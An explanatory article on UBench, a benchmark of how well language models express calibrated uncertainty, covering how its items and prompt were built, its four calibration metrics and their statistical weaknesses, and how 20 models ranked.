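# UBench: a benchmark of how well language models express uncertainty

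## What UBench is and how its questions are built

UBench is a set of 11,978 multiple-choice questions that tests how well large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, express uncertainty. Each item pairs a question with one proposed answer, which may be correct or incorrect. The model picks one of ten probability bands, from 0–10% up to 90–100%, for how likely the proposed answer is to be correct. The score depends on how closely each band matches the share of answers placed in it that were correct. *UBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark and reports results for 20 models.

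Language models often word their mistakes as fluently as their correct answers. A reader who knew which answers were doubtful could check those and rely on the rest. This only works if the model expresses more doubt about the answers it gets wrong.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence is the probability a model gives in words or by choosing an option. A language model produces text one word or word-piece (a "token") at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Anyone with access to these probabilities can use them as a second measure of confidence, which may disagree with the stated one. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, a later comparison of 80 models, treats the two as separate methods and adds a third, based on verbal hedges.

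Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A model can easily have one without the other. Suppose a model rates twenty answers, ten correct and ten incorrect, and gives each of them 50%. Its calibration is perfect because half of the answers are correct, but its ratings don't help distinguish the correct answers from the incorrect ones. Suppose a second model gives 60% to each of the correct answers and 40% to each of the incorrect ones. Its discrimination is perfect because any cut-off between 40% and 60% separates the two groups, but its calibration is poor because all of the answers it rated at 60% were correct and none of those it rated at 40% were. A model that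 gave 90% to ten answers, nine of them correct, and 10% to the other ten, one of them correct, would do well on both measures.

UBench measures calibration. Its four error figures all compare confidence with accuracy band by band, and none of them measures discrimination directly.

### The gap in 2024

Researchers already had several ways to measure a model's uncertainty when the first version of UBench came out. Wang and Zhang's group objected that each needed access to the model's internals, extra training or a lot of computation.

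The nearest predecessor to UBench was a benchmark from Tencent AI Lab, University College London and the University of Macau. In *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) argued that leaderboards leave out uncertainty, and that two models with the same accuracy can differ a good deal in how unsure they are. They tested models on five language tasks with 10,000 items each, using a technique called conformal prediction. It uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options to build a set of options that contains the correct one in, say, 90% of cases. A larger set indicates a more uncertain model. This method gives a statistical guarantee that a model's own statements cannot give, but it requires the probabilities, and companies that sell access to closed models often return only text or only some of the probabilities.

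Sampling methods avoid that problem. Xiong and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), asked a model the same question several times and took agreement among the answers as a sign of confidence. They also asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. Sampling works on any model that returns text, but each sample requires another call. Wang and colleagues drew five samples per question when they ran this method for comparison.

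Other approaches need training or labelled data. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to state its confidence in words. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues studied in 2017, fits only a single number, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. It still needs questions with known answers (500 in the UBench comparison) and access to the model's probabilities.

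UBench needs only one text reply per item, so it works on both closed and open models. The model must be able to follow instructions, however. A base model, which has been trained to continue text but not to act on requests, may never pick an option. UBench's developers named this as a limitation of the first version.

UBench's format also resembles an earlier one. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the word "True". UBench also asks about a proposed answer, but the benchmark supplies that answer, and the confidence comes from the option the model chooses, so the test doesn't need access to the model's internal probabilities.

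### Authors and versions

UBench has ten authors. Xunzhi Wang and Zhuowei Zhang contributed equally, and Mengting Hu is the corresponding author. The group is based mainly at Nankai University in Tianjin, with other members at the Institute for Advanced Algorithms Research in Shanghai and at Tianjin University of Science and Technology.

The first version of UBench came out on 18 June 2024, with 3,978 questions and results for 15 models. The revision of 4 June 2025 has 11,978 questions and results for 20 models, and it appeared that July in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, at the association's annual meeting in Vienna. The revision dropped GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Baichuan2 and added GPT-4o, DeepSeek V2.5 and the Qwen2.5 series. Because the questions also changed, scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, even for a model that appears in both.

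### Where the questions come from

Wang and colleagues took almost all of UBench's questions from 24 public datasets that other researchers had built to test language models, and sorted the datasets into four categories. They used a dataset's test portion if it was fully accessible and its development portion otherwise.

| Category | Datasets | What they ask |
|---|---|---|
| Language (4) | WiC, WSC, CoLA, QQP | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences; what a pronoun refers to; whether a sentence is grammatical; whether two questions mean the same |
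| Knowledge (5) | CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA, popqa-parents-lying, Natural Questions, WikiQA | Everyday facts, popular misconceptions, family relations of well-known people, real search-engine queries |
| Understanding (8) | RACE, MMLU, LogiQA, SWAG, Cosmos QA, Social IQA, DialogSum, CommonGen | School reading tests, exam questions in many subjects, logic puzzles in prose, what happens next in a scene, how people feel and why, whether a summary fits a dialogue, sentences that combine a few set words |
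| Reasoning (7) | GSM8K, AQuA, AddSub, MultiArith, SingleEq, SVAMP, PIQA | Arithmetic and algebra word problems; in PIQA, how to do everyday physical tasks |

UBench's category names are only a rough guide to what the questions test. The understanding category includes MMLU, which mostly tests academic knowledge, and LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning. Six of the seven reasoning datasets are mathematical word problems, several of them simple enough for primary school, so the reasoning score largely measures whether a model can recognise the correct result of a short calculation.

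Each dataset contributes 500 items, which would make 12,000, but the published total is 11,978. The first version listed 20 datasets, and 200 items from each would have made 4,000, but it had 3,978. Both totals are 22 short, which suggests that the later version kept the original items and added exactly 8,000, and that the shortfall dates from 2024.

### Positive and negative samples

Each item's prompt proposes a single answer, called the candidate answer, which is correct in a positive sample and incorrect in a negative one. If the source is a multiple-choice test, its wrong options can serve as incorrect candidates. For a yes-or-no task such as CoLA, the incorrect candidate can be the opposite of the correct label, such as "acceptable" for an ungrammatical sentence.

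Arithmetic problems usually come with only a solution. Where a dataset had no wrong answers, GPT-4 wrote them. GPT-4's instructions were to write an incorrect answer similar to the correct one and to be completely sure that it was wrong. They included a worked example in which Dana runs, walks and skips at different speeds. She covers 18 miles in six hours, and the sample wrong answer is 12. This error is well chosen because she covers 12 miles while running, and a careless solver could stop there.

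Other negative samples are much easier to reject. For example, "glove compartment" is a candidate answer to "Who might wear dark glasses indoors?" A WikiQA item asks how long the wrestler Mickie James was with WWE, and its incorrect candidate is a biographical sentence that does not mention the length of her time there. The sentence may be true, but it counts as incorrect because it does not answer the question. A model can put such candidates in the lowest band by reading the question, without knowing anything about the subject, so low confidence on a negative sample does not always show knowledge.

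Two senior master's students then verified each item independently, and a third person, usually an experienced supervisor, settled disagreements. They corrected unsuitable items by hand and discussed them until they agreed. All the checkers were unpaid volunteers.

Some doubtful labels remained after the checks. One CoLA question is whether the syntax of "It loved Sandy" is acceptable, and the answer labelled correct is "unacceptable". Most English speakers would find nothing wrong with the grammar, though the sentence is odd without context. In one run, GLM4-flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, analyzed the subject, verb and object, judged the sentence acceptable, and chose 40–50%. Under UBench's label, a higher band would have scored better. When a label is wrong, UBench gives better scores to models that are more confident in the wrong answer.

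Wang and colleagues do not state what share of the samples is positive. This share determines how often a model that always chose the top band would be right. For some datasets, a reader can work it out from the results tables, because each model's error figures depend on how many candidate answers fell into each band and how many of those were correct. Where a model used only two or three bands, those counts can be calculated from the error figures. The calculations for this report take the middle of each band as the stated probability. GPT-4's figures on GSM8K fit 118 items in the top band, 94 of them correct, and 82 in the bottom band, 6 of them correct, for a total of 100 correct candidates out of 200. Its figures for MultiArith, SingleEq and popqa-parents-lying also fit 100 out of 200, and those for InternLM2.5-20B, a model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, fit 250 out of 500 on WSC. An even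 split therefore looks like the design, though five datasets do not prove it for all 24.

The same arithmetic turns up something else: on those four datasets GPT-4 seems to have faced 200 items each and not the full 500.

### The prompt

UBench presents every item in the same prompt template. The template first assigns the model a role, in wording that varies by task. It then tells the model to read the question and the answer, consider how likely the answer is to be correct, and choose the option that best reflects that belief. Next, it instructs the model to think step by step and to reply with a single letter in brackets after the word "Answer". A note explains that 75% confidence, for example, means a 75% chance that the answer is correct. The template ends with any background text the task needs, the question, the candidate answer and the ten options, from A (0–10%) to J (90–100%).

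UBench calls these options "confidence intervals", which is also the statistical term for a range that is likely to contain an unknown quantity. "Confidence band" is a better name, because each option is a slice of the probability scale. Neighbouring bands share end points, so a model that estimates exactly 10% could choose either A or B.

One example comes from Cosmos QA, a dataset of questions about short everyday stories, and involves a cork and a nose. When Mistral-7B, a small open model from the French company Mistral AI, was given the question with its correct answer, it chose 80–90%. When given an incorrect answer instead, it reasoned that the cork was very unlikely to reach the brain and chose 0–10%. The model was right to choose a high range for the correct answer and a low one for the incorrect answer, but a single item can't show whether 80–90% was the right amount of confidence.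 That depends on what share of all the candidate answers Mistral-7B placed in that range were correct.

The instruction to think step by step does not always make a model reason before it chooses a band. In the published transcripts, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B analyse the answer first and name a band at the end, while GPT-4 and Qwen-max name the band in the first line and explain it afterwards. Because a language model generates text in order, an explanation that comes after the band cannot have influenced the choice.

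Wang's group used the ten options instead of asking for a free number, the most obvious way to get a stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues found that models asked for a percentage mostly reply with a multiple of five between 80 and 100, which leaves most of the scale unused and makes the figures look more exact than they are. Ten options show the model the whole range, including the low end, and a program can read the reply as a single letter. But the options are less precise than a free number. A model that is 91% sure and one that is 99% sure both choose J, although the first expects to be wrong about one time in eleven and the second one time in a hundred.

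The larger departure from ordinary use is that the model judges an answer it did not produce. Someone who asks a chatbot a question gets the answer the model found most plausible, and wants to know how far to trust it. In UBench, the candidate answers come from a dataset or from GPT-4, and about half are wrong by design, if the split above holds throughout. Some errors are easier to spot than to avoid, as in the glove compartment example, and a model may also judge its own answers more leniently than answers from elsewhere. The model also sees only one candidate at a time, so its ratings of rival answers to the same question need not be consistent. It could give 80–90% to each of two answers that cannot both be true.

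## How UBench turns answers into scores

Once a model has replied, a program finds the letter it chose and converts it to the midpoint of that confidence band. A becomes 0.05, B becomes 0.15, and so on up to J, which becomes 0.95. Wang and colleagues write the rule as

$$\text{Conf}(X) = (O(X) - O(A)) \times 0.1 + 0.05$$

where O(X) is the number of the letter X in the ASCII character code, so O(X) − O(A) is how many places X comes after A. However sure a model is, its reply counts as 95% at most and 5% at least.

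The program then calculates each band's accuracy, which is the share of its candidate answers that are correct. This accuracy doesn't measure how often the model gets things right, so a low value can be good. In band A, for example, only about 5% of the candidates should be correct. A band's gap is the distance between its accuracy and its midpoint, and UBench calculates all its scores from these gaps.

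### The four measures

Let $n_b$ be the number of answers in band $b$, $N$ the total number of answers, $a_b$ the band's accuracy and $c_b$ its midpoint. $B$ is the number of bands, and $B_{0.5}$ is the number with midpoints above 0.5.

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|a_b - c_b| \qquad\qquad \text{MCE} = \max_b |a_b - c_b|$$

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b |a_b - c_b| \qquad\qquad \text{TACE} = \frac{1}{B_{0.5}}\sum_{b:\,c_b > 0.5} |a_b - c_b|$$

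$$\text{UBench average} = \frac{\text{ECE} + \text{MCE} + \text{ACE} + \text{TACE}}{4}$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap. The average calibration error (ACE) weights every band equally, and its thresholded version (TACE) does the same for the bands above 50%. The published scores are in percentage points, and lower is better.

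The formulas don't specify how to treat a band that contains no answers. The paper gives the number of bands as ten, but the published figures only make sense if ACE and TACE skip the empty ones. On the arithmetic dataset MultiArith, GPT-4 has an ECE of 5.40, an ACE of 5.24, and an MCE and a TACE that are both 6.61. MCE and TACE would be equal if GPT-4 used only one band above 50% and that band had the largest gap. Dividing by all five upper bands would have given a TACE of 1.32. A calculation for this report reproduces all four figures to the second decimal with 112 answers at J, 99 of them correct, and 88 at A, one of them correct.

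Other researchers use the name ACE for a different measure. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) introduced an "adaptive" calibration error, which moves the boundaries between bands until each band holds the same number of predictions, in order to concentrate on the regions where a model makes most of its predictions. UBench's ACE does nearly the opposite, because its boundaries are fixed and it gives a band with one answer the same weight as a band with 300. *h-calibration* (2025), which is about correcting the probabilities of classifiers, defines ACE as UBench does.

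The same ambiguity affects TACE. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) uses "TA" to mean "thresholded adaptive". According to that review, the inventors of the adaptive measure recommend it over standard ECE, but their recommendation does not apply to the measure that UBench calls ACE.

### What one answer can do

Suppose a model rates 100 candidate answers and uses three bands.

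| Band | Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5.0 |
| I | 85% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 85.0 |
| A | 5% | 49 | 5 | 10.2% | 5.2 |

This model's confidence is close to its accuracy on 99 of its 100 answers. The other answer, at I, contributes only 0.85 to the ECE of 5.9, but it alone sets the MCE at 85, makes up most of the ACE of 31.7, and raises the TACE to 45. The four scores average 41.9, and would average 5.1 without that answer.

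Small changes to that one answer move the score a long way.

| The 100th answer | ECE | MCE | ACE | TACE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At I, incorrect | 5.9 | 85.0 | 31.7 | 45.0 | 41.9 |
| At I, correct | 5.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| At B, correct | 5.9 | 85.0 | 31.7 | 5.0 | 31.9 |
| Left out | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

In the answer at B, the model gave 15% to a candidate that was correct. The gap is 85, the same as for the incorrect answer at I, but TACE does not count it because B is below 50%. UBench therefore penalises a mistake made with high confidence more than an equally large one made with low confidence, which is reasonable if overconfidence does more harm.

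The difference between the first two rows is harder to defend. A perfectly calibrated model that says 85% will still be wrong 15% of the time, so one incorrect answer at I doesn't show bad calibration. But a band with a single answer can only have an accuracy of 0% or 100%, so even this model would have an expected gap of 25.5 points there (a 15% chance of an 85-point gap and an 85% chance of a 15-point gap). In the 40–50% band, the expected gap from a single answer would be 49.5 points.

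In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) could check this kind of effect directly because they built simulated cases, such as loan defaults and peer-review decisions, in which they knew the exact probability of each outcome. They measured multicalibration error, which is the largest gap across groups of cases as well as across bands. In two of their three simulated settings, the error was above zero even when they entered the true probabilities as the predictions. They explain that taking absolute values and then a maximum can turn sampling noise into apparent error. Their measure, however, multiplies each gap by the share of cases behind it before taking the maximum. In the example above, that would shrink the gap at I from 85 to 0.85, and the largest weighted gap would be 2.6, at A.

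### Thin bands in the published results

The published results contain the same pattern. These are some of the figures for GPT-4o, with a last column calculated here.

| Dataset | ECE | MCE | ACE | TACE | Average | Most the worst band can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.88 | 25.00 | 10.22 | 4.18 | 10.57 | 11.5% |
| SVAMP | 3.52 | 65.00 | 30.31 | 41.47 | 35.08 | 5.4% |
| AddSub | 5.22 | 85.00 | 28.60 | 41.14 | 39.99 | 6.1% |
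| SingleEq | 5.34 | 85.00 | 36.67 | 55.00 | 45.50 | 6.3% |
| Cosmos QA | 42.11 | 45.00 | 26.44 | 22.50 | 34.01 | 93.6% |

The last column follows from the definition of ECE. The worst band contributes its gap times its share of the answers, and this product cannot exceed the ECE. On AddSub, the band's share is therefore at most 5.22 ÷ 85, or 6.1%. If GPT-4o rated all 500 answers, the band held at most 30 of them and possibly only one.

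GPT-4o has a worse UBench average on AddSub than on Cosmos QA, even though its confidence was typically off by about five points on AddSub and about 42 on Cosmos QA. Its worst average across all 24 datasets is on SingleEq, where its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 5.34.

The contrast is even sharper for GPT-4 on two sets of arithmetic word problems. Its ECE is 5.40 on MultiArith and 6.50 on SVAMP, but its average is 5.96 on MultiArith and 47.56 on SVAMP. On MultiArith, GPT-4 used only the top and bottom bands. On SVAMP, at least one band had a gap of 85 and, by the same reasoning as before, held at most 7.6% of the answers. A model that uses only two bands is unlikely to have one with very few answers, so the average tends to favour models that use less of the scale.

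The MCE figures also suggest that some bands hold very few answers. Every band's midpoint ends in 5 when written as a percentage. A band with one or two answers can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, so the gap between its accuracy and its midpoint also ends in 5. For GPT-4o, 17 of the 24 MCE figures end in 5. A larger band can also produce such a figure, for instance if every answer in it is wrong, but this would be uncommon in well-filled bands with mixed results.

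Averaging over datasets does not remove the problem. GPT-4o's overall scores are plain means of its 24 results:

| | ECE | MCE | ACE | TACE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, mean of 24 datasets | 13.64 | 47.75 | 20.90 | 21.39 | 25.92 |

UBench computes the gaps separately for each dataset and gives every dataset equal weight. The worst band of each dataset therefore counts in full, and MCE makes up 46% of the sum behind the final score, compared with 13% for ECE. Pooling all the answers and computing the gaps once would have given most bands plenty of answers, but overconfidence on one dataset could then have cancelled underconfidence on another. Equal weighting also means that the eight datasets in the understanding category count for twice as much as the four in language.

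### A good score without any knowledge

Suppose a model ignores the question and always picks F, the 50–60% band. If half of the candidate answers are correct, F has an accuracy of 50% and a midpoint of 55%, a gap of 5 points. Because the model uses no other band, ECE, MCE, ACE, TACE and their average are all 5. By comparison, GPT-4o, the best model tested, scored 25.92.

This does not depend much on the exact share of correct candidates. The strategy would beat GPT-4o's score with any share between about 30% and 80%. At 55%, it would score zero, the best possible score.

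A model that knows every answer would assign J to every correct candidate and A to every incorrect one. Its accuracy would be 100% at J, where the midpoint is 95%, and 0% at A, where the midpoint is 5%. Both gaps are 5 points, so the average is again 5. UBench therefore gives this model the same score as one that cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones at all.

Part of this tie comes from the midpoints, which prevent a model from expressing complete certainty. The rest arises because a well-calibrated model does not necessarily give its correct answers higher confidence than its incorrect ones. For that reason, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC next to ECE. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with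 ties counting as half. The model that always picks F would score 50%, no better than guessing, and the model that knows everything would score 100%.

In the same work, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a method that rewards accurate confidence as well as correct answers. Its ECE fell during training, but its AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its ratings among a few values it used often, which improved the average match between confidence and accuracy but did not make the ratings better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

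Dai and colleagues avoid the problem by using a different main score, the KL divergence between the reported and true probabilities, which is zero only when the two agree on every case. If a forecaster always reports the outcome's overall frequency, this score penalises it for ignoring any useful information in the case descriptions. UBench cannot use that score because its candidates are either correct or incorrect and have no known true probability. It could instead report AUROC, or a score that compares each answer's confidence with its outcome, such as the Brier score.

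There is no evidence that any tested model used the constant strategy on purpose. But a developer could easily train a model to do well on UBench by using this strategy, and a cautious model that clusters its ratings near the middle would get credit for doing so.

### The case for four measures

Wang and colleagues use four measures because ECE alone can nearly hide a rare but extreme error. They cite GPT-4o, which had the lowest ECE of any model on the reasoning datasets (6.01) but came third because its MCE was 52.86. They think a user may care a great deal about the few cases in which a model is confidently wrong.

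The concern is sound, because if a model were wrong every time it said 80–90%, anyone relying on that band would want to know, even if the model seldom used it. But MCE does not distinguish such a habit from a single unlucky answer. *h-calibration* leaves MCE out of its evaluation on the grounds that relying on one band of limited and varying size makes the measure very sensitive to noise and to where the boundaries between bands fall. Averaging the four measures makes this worse, because one band above 50% with few answers in it can raise MCE, ACE and TACE at the same time, so the three are not independent warnings.

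The UBench paper contains some evidence of how large the noise is. In a comparison with other methods, Wang's group drew three samples of 100 questions each and reported the spread of the results. For Mistral-7B on Cosmos QA they were:

| Measure | Mean | Spread over three samples |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 26.24 | ±1.68 |
| ACE | 34.18 | ±3.76 |
| TACE | 39.49 | ±14.23 |
| MCE | 68.33 | ±23.09 |

MCE varied almost fourteen times as much as ECE for the same model on the same dataset. Three MCEs of 55, 55 and 95 would give exactly the published mean and spread, and all three end in 5, as they would if they came from bands containing very few answers. A 23-point change in MCE moves the UBench average by almost six points if the other measures stay the same. The main results use more questions and many datasets, so they should be steadier, but they have no error bars.

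Knowing how many answers fall in each band would settle most of these doubts. If every answer in the 80–90% band were wrong, UBench would report a gap of 85 whether the band contained one answer or thirty. With one answer, a 95% statistical interval for the band's true accuracy would run from 0% to 97.5%, which includes the stated 85%. With thirty, the interval would end at about 12%, and the model would clearly be overconfident.

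A table showing the number of answers and the number of correct answers in each band would let readers tell these cases apart, merge bands with few answers, or set a minimum band size for MCE. They could also calculate AUROC from the same table without running the model again. Researchers can estimate error bars for the averages by repeatedly resampling the questions, which would show which differences between models are larger than the noise.

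## How models ranked and what changed their scores

GLM4, a small open model from Zhipu and Tsinghua University, had the best UBench average in 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4 just behind it. GPT-4o led in 2025, followed by Alibaba's Qwen-max, and GLM4 dropped to eighth. The table lists both rankings. Its last column gives each 2025 model's expected calibration error (ECE) and, in brackets, its rank by ECE alone. The number before "B" in many model names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

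| Place | 2024 average | 2025 average | 2025 ECE (place) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GLM4-9B, 28.92 | GPT-4o, 25.92 | 13.64 (2) |
| 2 | GPT-4, 30.29 | Qwen-max, 26.66 | 18.46 (6) |
| 3 | Llama-3-8B, 30.40 | Yi-1.5-34B, 27.15 | 19.75 (9) |
| 4 | InternLM2-7B, 31.08 | DeepSeek V2.5, 28.16 | 20.64 (10) |
| 5 | ErnieBot, 32.23 | GLM4-flash, 28.75 | 17.03 (3) |
| 6 | Qwen-max, 32.29 | Qwen2.5-72B, 29.02 | 13.00 (1) |
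| 7 | Qwen-plus, 32.56 | Llama-3-8B, 29.31 | 19.65 (8) |
| 8 | Qwen-turbo, 33.38 | GLM4-9B, 30.09 | 17.79 (5) |
| 9 | Mistral-7B, 36.37 | GPT-4, 30.13 | 17.65 (4) |
| 10 | ChatGLM3-6B, 36.42 | Llama-3.1-8B, 32.09 | 21.19 (11) |
| 11 | GPT-3.5, 40.55 | ErnieBot, 32.37 | 23.22 (14) |
| 12 | Qwen1.5-7B, 41.10 | InternLM2.5-7B, 33.34 | 26.10 (16) |
| 13 | Llama-2-13B, 41.14 | Qwen2.5-14B, 34.48 | 27.56 (19) |
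| 14 | ChatGLM2-6B, 43.44 | InternLM2.5-20B, 34.59 | 22.21 (13) |
| 15 | Baichuan2-13B, 46.70 | Llama-3.1-70B, 34.59 | 18.56 (7) |
| 16 | | Mistral-7B, 35.03 | 22.01 (12) |
| 17 | | Qwen2.5-32B, 35.08 | 27.45 (17, tied) |
| 18 | | Qwen2.5-7B, 35.65 | 27.45 (17, tied) |
| 19 | | Qwen2-7B, 38.66 | 36.82 (20) |
| 20 | | ChatGLM3-6B, 40.67 | 25.23 (15) |

Newer models have long since replaced all of these, and there appear to be no published UBench scores for models from 2025 or 2026. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites UBench and tests 15 newer models, but it uses its own questions.

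GPT-4 and Baidu's ErnieBot each have almost the same average in 2024 and 2025. Wang and colleagues say they ran these two models on only a third of the 2025 questions to save resources, but they seem to have reused the 2024 results. Averaged over the 20 datasets in the first version, GPT-4's 2025 figures give an ECE of 17.62 and a maximum calibration error (MCE) of 50.54, and ErnieBot's give 23.97 and 52.89 (calculated here). All four match the 2024 table to the second decimal. Reuse would also explain why GPT-4's figures on several datasets are consistent with 200 items rather than 500.

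### The ranking by ECE alone

A band with very few answers can dominate the UBench average, whereas ECE counts every answer equally. When the 20 models are ranked by ECE instead, seven move by five places or more. Qwen2.5-72B rises from sixth to first and Llama-3.1-70B from fifteenth to seventh, while Yi-1.5-34B falls from third to ninth.

Wang and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B do much better on ECE than on the other measures. They take this as a sign that the other measures complement ECE and that the average is the right basis for a ranking. But noisy measures would also disagree with ECE, so the disagreement alone doesn't show that the other measures add information.

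The clearest mismatch between rank and ECE is in the reasoning category. Llama-3-8B ranked first with an ECE of 16.01, while Llama-3.1-70B ranked eighteenth despite a lower (better) ECE of 11.86. Their MCEs were 42.78 and 73.70, respectively, but without the number of answers in each confidence band, we can't tell how much of that difference is noise.

ECE also shows differences between kinds of question more clearly than the average does. GPT-4o's ECE was about three times as high on language as on reasoning (18.54 against 6.01), but its average was only about 18% higher (31.37 against 26.51). A likely reason is that a model can check most of the reasoning candidates by doing the arithmetic, whereas deciding whether a sentence is grammatical is more a matter of judgement, and some of the grammar labels are doubtful.

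### Model size

Wang and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three open model series. They concluded that the larger Llama 3.1 and InternLM2.5 models were less reliable than the smaller ones, and that Qwen2.5 followed no clear trend. When measured by ECE, however, the larger models in the first two series were more reliable.

| Series | Sizes | Average | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | 32.09, 34.59 | 21.19, 18.56 |
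| InternLM2.5 | 7B, 20B | 33.34, 34.59 | 26.10, 22.21 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 35.65, 34.48, 35.08, 29.02 | 27.45, 27.56, 27.45, 13.00 |

Oddly, the ECE of the Qwen2.5 series hardly changes from 7B to 32B and then halves at 72B. Most of the difference comes from particular datasets. On CommonsenseQA, Cosmos QA and PIQA, the three smaller models all have ECEs between 41 and 45, while the 72B model has 7.14, 9.79 and 6.50. If half the candidates are correct, a model that tossed a coin between the top and bottom confidence bands would have an expected ECE of about 45. Qwen2.5-32B is unlikely to be that poor at questions about everyday situations, especially as its ECE on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K was 8.80.

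How these models handled the format, or how the researchers ran them, seems to explain the results better than a lack of knowledge does. Wang and colleagues used an outside hosting service for their largest models, so the jump at 72B may coincide with a change in the setup. But the hosting cannot fully explain the results, because GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B also have ECEs above 42 on Cosmos QA, where Llama-3-8B has 6.82.

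UBench can't settle whether size improves calibration, because it has two series of two models each and one series that behaves this strangely. Other evidence suggests that it does. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the larger model of each generation had the better Brier score in every family they compared. Ye and colleagues reported that larger models may be more uncertain than smaller ones, but this is compatible with better calibration, because an overconfident model can become better calibrated by becoming less certain.

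The 2024 version also concluded that models tend to become more reliable with each upgrade. That held for some later pairs, such as Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but Llama-3.1-8B did worse than Llama-3-8B on both the average and ECE.

### Open and closed models

A model is open if anyone can download its parameters, and closed if its developer only provides access to it. Wang and colleagues compared the three best models of each kind and concluded that good open models are about as reliable as closed ones. The closed models scored 27.11 and the open ones 28.11, a difference of 1.00 point. Across all the models, the difference is 4.42 points, with 28.77 for closed models and 33.19 for open ones.

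Neither comparison between open and closed models is quite fair. There are 15 open models and five closed ones, so taking the top three from each compares the best fifth of the open group with more than half of the closed group. The full open group includes eight models with fewer than ten billion parameters, among them ChatGLM3-6B, which was already old by 2025. The developers of the closed models do not disclose their sizes, so the groups cannot be matched by size.

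The narrower claim, that the best open models could keep up with closed ones, holds on ECE. Qwen2.5-72B had the lowest ECE of all 20 models. If the top three models in each group are also chosen by ECE, the closed models average 16.11 and the open models 16.45 (calculated here).

### Changing the prompt

To see whether the role and the step-by-step instruction in the prompt matter, Wang's group removed them separately and together for three models. These are the resulting UBench averages:

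| Model | Full prompt | No step-by-step | No role | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30.13 | 30.29 | 32.74 | 32.08 |
| GLM4-flash | 28.75 | 33.89 | 29.80 | 39.65 |
| GLM4-9B | 30.09 | 33.97 | 29.61 | 34.90 |
| Mean change | | +3.06 | +1.06 | +5.89 |

(The paper's text gives the last change as 5.62, but its own table yields 5.89.)

Step-by-step reasoning had a clearer benefit on ECE than on the average. Without the instruction to reason this way, ECE rose by 2.90 points for GPT-4, 9.62 for GLM4-flash and 8.97 for GLM4-9B. GPT-4's average barely changed because its MCE fell.

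The evidence that the role instruction helps is weak. In 2024 Wang and colleagues ran the same experiment with ChatGLM2 in place of GLM4-flash, and both ChatGLM2 and GLM4 scored better without a role. Across the three models tested that year, removing the role improved the average by 0.60 points, while removing the step-by-step instruction worsened it by only 0.20 (calculated here). The 2025 conclusion that both instructions generally help therefore depends in large part on the change of one model.

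GPT-4's three reduced-prompt rows are also identical in the 2024 and 2025 versions, though the benchmark had tripled in size. The 2025 table compares them with a full-prompt score that includes four new datasets. Removing the step-by-step instruction did not change GPT-4's average from the matching 2024 full-prompt score of 30.29.

### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. The main UBench results use a temperature near zero. Wang and colleagues then raised it in steps, to 2.0 for GPT-4 and GLM4-9B and to 1.0, the highest value its provider allowed, for GLM4-flash.

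| Model and temperature | ECE | MCE | ACE | TACE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B, near 0 | 17.79 | 53.78 | 23.92 | 24.86 | 30.09 |
| GLM4-9B, 2.0 | 16.55 | 32.76 | 16.63 | 18.26 | 21.05 |
| GLM4-flash, near 0 | 17.03 | 50.79 | 22.44 | 24.74 | 28.75 |
| GLM4-flash, 1.0 | 17.04 | 37.16 | 17.14 | 19.52 | 22.72 |
| GPT-4, near 0 | 17.25 | 44.94 | 22.13 | 22.87 | 26.80 |
| GPT-4, 2.0 | 21.63 | 64.58 | 29.35 | 29.40 | 36.24 |

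GLM4-9B improved by nine points, enough to lift it from eighth place to well ahead of GPT-4o's score at a temperature near zero. Wang's group attributes this to the replies containing more reasoning at higher temperatures, which may have led to better choices of band. If that were the main cause, ECE should have fallen substantially too, but it fell by only 1.24 points for GLM4-9B and not at all for GLM4-flash. Nearly all of the gain is in the measures that are sensitive to bands with few answers. MCE alone accounts for 58% of GLM4-9B's gain (calculated here).

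A more likely cause is that random choices spread the answers over more of the scale, which leaves fewer bands with only one or two answers.

GPT-4 moved in the opposite direction, from 26.80 to 36.24. The same mechanism could partly explain this, because a stray answer in a previously empty band counts heavily. But GPT-4's ECE also rose by more than four points, so its calibration seems to have worsened.

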